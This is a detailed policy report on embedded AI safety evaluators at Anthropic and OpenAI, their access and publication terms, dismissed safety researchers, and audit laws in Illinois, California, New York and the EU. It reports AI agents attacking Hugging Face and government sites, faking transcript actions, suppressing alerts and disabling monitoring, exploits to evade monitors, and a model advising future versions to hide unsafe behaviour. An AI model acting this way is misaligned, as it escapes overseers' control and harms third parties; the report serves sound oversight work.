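However, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by newcomers while they learned how its models work. Their inexperience is a good reason to comment on a draft but a weaker reason for a veto, since a comment is enough to correct a beginner's mistake. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

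Both companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators had discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such bar can apply only to individual evaluators. An observer might protect secrets well, but would also discourage most engineers from describing a colleague's mistake.

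The harder problem is that some secrets are also evidence about risk. A company may regard the way its model reasons as a valuable part of the design, but an evaluator needs to know whether people can read that reasoning. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

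### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, while UA.News lists these as grounds for redaction. If this material is only redacted, METR could still take into account design details that it could not publish.

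METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of three:

- On the first tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- On the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.
- On the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those on the second.

SecureBio is on the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, a subject METR had said it lacked the expertise to judge. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period makes sense for both sides, but it means SecureBio needs Anthropic's goodwill to publish this review and to get better terms for the next. Since Anthropic has announced the review, outsiders will at least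 notice if it isn't published.

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents.

### The agreements compared

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who run them; Goodfire, which sells tools for analysing a model's internals; and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. The table compares their terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. The details come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, announcements quoted by thezvi, and press reports. Dashes mark terms these sources don't specify.

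| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Models and records | Much of what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring records | Model internals, during training runs | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
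| Who approves staff and interviews | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | OpenAI chooses which employees may talk; Apollo can suggest names | – | – | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and the researchers it can consult |
| Payment | None | – | – | None | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories, which METR can contest in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | – | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
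| Editorial control | METR; no veto | Apollo, with limits on what employees tell it | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | – | Transluce, but no results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | – | – | – | – | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| What may be said about refused access | Can explain redactions | Can list questions it could not assess and statements OpenAI would not confirm | – | – | Will report each request, the answer and the effect |
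| Duty to answer recommendations | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Transluce's terms are the clearest. If OpenAI refuses to give it the results of a test, readers will learn about the request, the refusal and what Transluce could not conclude as a result. Transluce will also give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints there directly.

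The last row is the weakest. Evaluators may find and publish a serious gap, and the company can only thank them in reply. The committee could fix this for Transluce without changing the contract by asking OpenAI's managers to reply in writing to each recommendation within, say, 90 days, the time US law gives the Secretary of Transportation to answer safety recommendations.

#### Repeating what an employee says

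Apollo agreed to an unusual rule that it cannot publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently.

If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor during a training run, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish if it finds one. If the records are missing, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That disclosure would look bad for OpenAI, so the rule is less one-sided than it seems.

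It is worse for the engineer, because OpenAI learns from the request for an attestation that somebody has talked. OpenAI chose who was allowed to talk, so it could probably guess who did. Apollo could make guessing harder by asking for several attestations at once, including some about facts it had found in documents.

### AEF-1 and METR's October proposals

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. That is strictly true, but the questions in AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes for outside evaluations in general, also apply to embedded ones. METR staff helped write AEF-1, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says it covers independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

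The OpenAI agreements whose length is known all exceed the minimum of four working weeks that AEF-1 suggests. Apollo has four months. Transluce has six weeks, which include Christmas and New Year, but even if it lost a whole week to the holidays it would have about five working weeks.

Independence is harder to judge. METR and Transluce take no payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use confidentiality as a reason to keep out an evaluator who had embarrassed it before. Transluce could address this by reporting how many of its proposed team members OpenAI rejected.

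All the OpenAI agreements let the company decide how much access to give, though Transluce can ask for more as it works. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unflattering (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo would have to take OpenAI's word for which of these reasons applied.

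METR's proposals go further. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. It also proposed a method for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that people running independent experiments should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have, including the training code.

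METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to what METR asked for. It provides roughly the access METR requested, except to the architecture, and METR can object publicly to redactions. Two other requests are less certain to be met. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment, but this is a weaker commitment than a right to private interviews. Anthropic also has no veto over publication, but that doesn't guarantee a publication date, so a long dispute over redactions could still leave a finding out of date.

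The gap is wider at OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. It will instead study one training run, though it can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. A single run is easier to examine thoroughly, but the choice of run matters, because OpenAI's retrospective review after the Hugging Face attack found that bad behaviour had grown during particular runs. METR cannot say much about the other runs.

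### Training runs and unreleased models

Little of the OpenAI work is a post-deployment audit in the ordinary sense. METR will examine a training run, and Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo's assessment covers four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
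4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim already looks doubtful for at least one model. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The third claim covers only deployment inside OpenAI.

There is a good case for this emphasis, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and outsiders cannot study an unreleased model without the company's help. Still, the arrangements would do little about another episode like the sycophancy update of 2025.

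Transluce's pilot is the closest. Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training and assess how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). A reviewer doing this in April 2025 might have pointed out that OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery.

However, Transluce may publish results only for released models, and it will see at least one that is internal-only. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on the public models and badly on the internal one, the public would see only the good results, while the board's committee would see both. The strongest models stay inside the company longest, so the restriction withholds the results that outsiders are least likely to get elsewhere. A compromise would be to publish each withheld result when the model is released, or after a fixed period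 if it never is.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader because METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. These could cover a failure in a product already in use, if METR chose to examine one.

### Objections to the OpenAI terms

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce agrees with them on the facts, saying its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

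Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' scopes are narrow, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

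Access to Slack would matter most for learning why OpenAI's staff let the testing continue, which METR could not ask in August. The reasons they gave one another at the time are probably in their messages, and an interview months later is a poor substitute.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Even if that is true, the access may fall short of the pledge. Access to an unreleased model's training data is much more than evaluators had two years ago, but an employee also has colleagues and a message archive to consult.

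Goodfire is an odd fit for the list. Thezvi says its work looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Better interpretability during training could well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit because the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers.

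Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator. Different tasks do need different access, but if OpenAI published a standard contract and explained each departure from it, unusually restrictive clauses would be easier to spot.

OpenAI also has a legal reason for caution. California sued the company at about the time of the announcement, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". His lawyers can read whatever the evaluators publish, which gives OpenAI a motive to redact even material that contains no trade secrets.

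#### Six people

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, since banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also a security company, was delighted by the news and hopes other companies copy it.

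Krell is right about the volume. Six people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 3.6 million words, or two or three agent transcripts if each runs to 1.5 million words. So the team must rely on samples and on AI models to do most of the reading, which brings the problems METR had in August. Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, though, the team can return the next week with a better question.

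### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while evaluators were still negotiating, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

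OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the company also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what else the researchers did.

The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also hear Transluce's complaints. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor models, and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

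Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, because the evidence is private. Whichever is right, the dispute may make staff less willing to talk to evaluators. Dutch air traffic controllers reported fewer incidents after a trial, even though the court punished nobody. OpenAI's remaining staff know that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that involved talking to evaluators, and those who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. Wang says the message to staff is that those who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

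One merit of an approved list is that the people on it know they may talk. OpenAI could make the list more useful by writing down which subjects they can discuss and promising not to discipline anyone who stays within them. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues gives employees some of the same protection, because it would be awkward to punish someone for following it.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR six weeks later, but the three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni says that in the week he left, auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating over something Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

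### What evaluators have published

Before the autumn agreements, METR tried shorter stays at both companies. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) says that Anthropic received a 26-page report and that some METR staff saw a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May, in its report on four companies.

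METR and Redwood Research then each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise. It ran from 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, to 11 August. That was 16 working days, short of the four weeks that AEF-1 suggests. They worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions (Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

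The public got a broad summary of the 61 pages OpenAI received. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions, but the terms of this pilot did not let METR and Redwood disclose redactions independently. Both evaluators said they expected more openness next time.

OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. On a tracker like the NTSB's, the item would probably stay open until OpenAI showed proof, which would be easy to produce by having someone try the exploits again. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the monitoring, and the old exploits would be a sensible place to start. The first exercise assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so the new parts need their own test.

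METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the October agreement. The first came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, so METR must have done most of the work earlier. The second, published on 5 November, covered automated research. NPR reports that this review's account of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's development of new models alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation. Anthropic's lack of a veto matters if it allows reports like that one to appear, though METR also published criticism under the older terms, when Anthropic could have blocked it.

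The four November agreements are too new to have produced much. Transluce's stay begins in early December. Apollo has announced two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion, but has not given a start date. Goodfire plans to publish findings as it goes.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI also signed September's White House accord, which includes independent evaluation, but none of them appears to have announced an embedded evaluator. Google and Meta took part in METR's early 2026 report on four companies, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark among its tests of companies' models. There is less evidence of outside evaluation at xAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access and free use of their models, but in 2025 xAI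 told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned any outside tests before release.

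## What laws and accords now require

No law yet requires Google, Meta or xAI to accept an outside audit. In September 2026 they signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also seems to have left the auditor's terms open, since evaluators and companies were still negotiating access and publication weeks later.

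Legislatures have started to set terms for audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a move from requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices to requiring someone else to verify them. The legal texts show only what companies must do. Investigators found few published audits under New York City's hiring law, though its text also looked demanding.

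### Illinois: checking a company against its own rules

Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

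The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a company to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, to publish a report with each new model, and to avoid materially false statements about these subjects. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit would not cover GPT-4o's flattery, or the company's duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

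Since the company writes the framework, it also sets much of the standard it is audited against. A company whose framework promised only the "holistic process" that OpenAI described to METR could hardly break that promise. The fine for breaching a framework is another reason to keep it vague. But the framework must cover some awkward subjects, such as the risks of internal use and of models getting around oversight. An Illinois auditor could therefore have asked why OpenAI's staff resumed testing before the attack on Hugging Face, provided that OpenAI's framework told staff how to respond to such alerts.

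The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's separate business relationship with Anthropic would disqualify it. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

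The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The wording covers documents broadly but does not mention interviewing staff or testing a model. If the company refused a request, the auditor could at least reveal this in the audit report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed.

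Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can. The state can request the report, but appears to be entitled only to the redacted version. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to see some of them.

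Any recommendations for improving compliance go into the report, and the company doesn't have to respond to them. It could be fined for the failure that prompted a recommendation, but not for ignoring the advice. The next year's auditor may come from a different firm and doesn't have to revisit earlier recommendations. Legislators could close this gap by adding one sentence that requires the company to publish a written reply to each recommendation alongside the report.

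The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate audit to cost at least $1 million, so a company could pay less by skipping its first audit than by commissioning it. The damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

### California and New York: disclosure first, auditors later

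California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in both (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither of the earlier laws requires a yearly audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Under SB 53, a large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

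California added two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", a version of the licensed verifiers that Fathom promotes. The agency must consider whether an applicant has the technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the client's control. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Illinois had enacted a mandatory audit two months earlier, though the office of SB 813's sponsor described the California bill as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

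Under AB 1405, only people on a state registry may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from 2029. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry and refer the case to prosecutors. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, METR could probably keep reviewing Anthropic's estimates of sabotage risk without registering, but it might need to register before checking whether a client had followed the framework that SB 53 requires.

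Legislators weakened AB 1405's rules on moving between auditors and AI companies before passing it. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also generally bans conflicts that would be expected to impair independence. A strict 12-month rule might have excluded many of the best auditors, since so few people are qualified, but the final version lets an auditor start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

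### The European Union: the regulator can look for itself

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to carry out "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing data on how their products perform in use. Providers will do this themselves, so it is not an outside audit. The duty does not apply yet.

The European Commission has closer control over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

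Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Grounds for a fine include refusing access and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, which can include withdrawing a model. An expert's suggestion has no force until the Commission adopts it, but after that the company can't simply decline.

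Signatories of a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The code makes exceptions for a model at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, and for a company that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Companies could plausibly claim the second exception at the moment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

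The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could use this access to look for a dangerous ability months after launch. Signatories pass any available reports from evaluators to the Commission's AI Office, subject to confidentiality, but they don't have to respond to the recommendations. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to deal with the risk.

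### Proposals in Australia and Washington

In October a bipartisan Australian parliamentary committee asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to introduce independent safety audits of leading AI companies. The auditors would have access to the companies' systems and would have to report risks and incidents to the government. The committee made the request after learning that OpenAI's experimental models had entered government websites without permission, including a portal holding Medicare statistics, and that OpenAI had taken months to identify the problem and inform the government. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by ABC News, the inquiry's final report was due at the end of November. The government had earlier said it wanted to introduce legislation on frontier models by the end of the year and expected Parliament to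 pass it in early 2027.

In the US, Congress has not passed a law requiring AI audits. Proposals include the FRONTIER Act, and legislators were still debating in mid-November whether to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

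The table compares the texts. A dash marks a term that does not arise or that the text or proposal appears to leave open.

| Regime | Who is examined, and by whom | Access | What others see | Duty to answer recommendations | Penalty on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers, by an auditor they hire | Necessary materials, unredacted | Summary and redacted report | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
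| California SB 53 (in force) | No required audit | – | Company's framework and model reports | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Companies that choose to hire a designated verifier | – | Verifier's yearly report to the state on its methods and funding | None | None |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Companies that hire a registered auditor | – | Details of registered auditors | None | None; auditors can lose registration |
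| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No required audit | – | Company's own disclosures | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Providers, by the Commission or its experts | Interface, source code, other technical means | – | Must carry out measures the Commission requests | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories, by outside evaluators | Strongest version, chain of thought, version with fewest safeguards | Summary, where needed | None | Indirect, under the AI Act |
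| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories, by an outside auditor | – | – | – | None |
| Australian committee's proposal | Leading companies, by independent experts | Company systems | Risks and incidents reported to the government | – | – |

A company that ignores the accord or SB 813 breaks no law. The Illinois law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act all carry fines. None of these regimes has a public tracker for audit recommendations. Europe's Digital Services Act comes closer, since it requires platforms to reply to their auditors in writing.

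### Why the Hugging Face attack triggered no mandatory report

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and a cyberattack by 700 agents sounds like one. But the definition has four branches:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt.
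2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the damage would have to be on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

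Goyal and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the incident did not trigger the duty, but the fourth branch is a closer call than their brief account suggests. That branch excludes deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and METR found that agents had faked some of the actions in their own transcripts. A regulator could argue that this was deception aimed at monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the faked actions were apparently small tests and fell well short of showing a greater risk of mass casualties. OpenAI makes that judgement first, and it holds the transcripts.

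Illinois uses the same four branches, so its law would not have covered the incident either. Three of the four mostly cover disasters that would be hard to hide anyway. Denmark's aviation law, by contrast, requires reports of near misses. An AI equivalent would require a report whenever an agent left its test environment or entered somebody else's system without permission.

Companies have partly filled the gap themselves. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency when unsure how much an incident mattered. But Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

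### California's suit against OpenAI

Although OpenAI had no reporting duty, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on 16 November under much older and broader law. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct amounts to a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

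Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also seeks financial penalties (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and cites its detailed technical report and the independent report as proof of its openness. No court has ruled on the allegations.

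The complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it. One, from October, disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another, a month later, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The suit is a hard case for anyone who wants companies to be candid, because a lawyer at a rival might well advise publishing less.

However, Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing too little. His office subpoenaed the company in September. In the complaint, he dismisses its response as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. Publishing nothing would therefore not have protected a company either, particularly with other states investigating. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined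 a coalition that demanded transparency from OpenAI after the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). Whether the suit makes companies more or less open will depend largely on whether judges give credit for voluntary disclosure. The safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues propose would guarantee some credit, but neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law contains one.

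The claim about misleading the public could also give voluntary promises some force. If a company signs the White House accord and never hires an auditor, or publicly tells an auditor that it has fixed something when it has not, a state could call that deceptive. This would help with companies that accept a recommendation and then do nothing, but it would also encourage companies to reply as vaguely as the US aviation regulator did after the Washington collision.

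### Whether an audit can be used in court

A court can usually make some use of an audit. A company's own published statements are the easiest to use, because a party's statements are generally admissible against it. An outside auditor's report is harder to admit as proof of what it describes, since the other side can object that it is hearsay, but lawyers can call its authors as witnesses or demand the records behind it. Companies have argued for a legal privilege protecting honest self-criticism, but a California appeals court refused to recognise one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

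A company could have its lawyers hire the auditor, which might bring the work under attorney-client privilege. The company would then have a strong reason never to publish the findings, because publishing them could forfeit the privilege.

Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving the injured person to disprove it. That would have given developers a reason to shop for a lenient auditor, as banks did for credit ratings. The final wording weakens that incentive and keeps the threat of lawsuits intact.

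None of these laws keeps an AI auditor's report out of damages suits, whereas federal law does so for the NTSB's accident reports. Illinois exempts an auditor's working papers from public records requests once they reach the state. But the exemption doesn't bind courts, and the officials who may hold the papers include the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the Act. If an engineer admits a mistake to an Illinois auditor, the auditor's notes could therefore reach the official who can sue her employer. The Australian proposal would require the auditor to report some of what she said.

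### Who may talk to an auditor

The Illinois whistleblower rules protect employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the state's emergency agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem, but the list does not include outside auditors. The rules also cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who notices a problem during a training run.

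California's SB 53 has a nearly identical list of recipients. Older state law also protects workers who testify to a public body or give it information about a suspected violation, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, but METR is not a public body. These provisions therefore would not clearly protect an employee who lost a job for telling METR about a danger, whichever side is right about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Adding "an independent auditor the developer has engaged" to the list would fix that.

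The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who work for a company's contractors, which could include an auditor's staff. Signatories of the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees from their own employer but not from the client.

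A non-punitive review would benefit most from a rule that keeps only the auditor's interview notes out of court. An engineer could then tell the auditor why her team ignored an alert, and a plaintiff could still obtain the alert itself.
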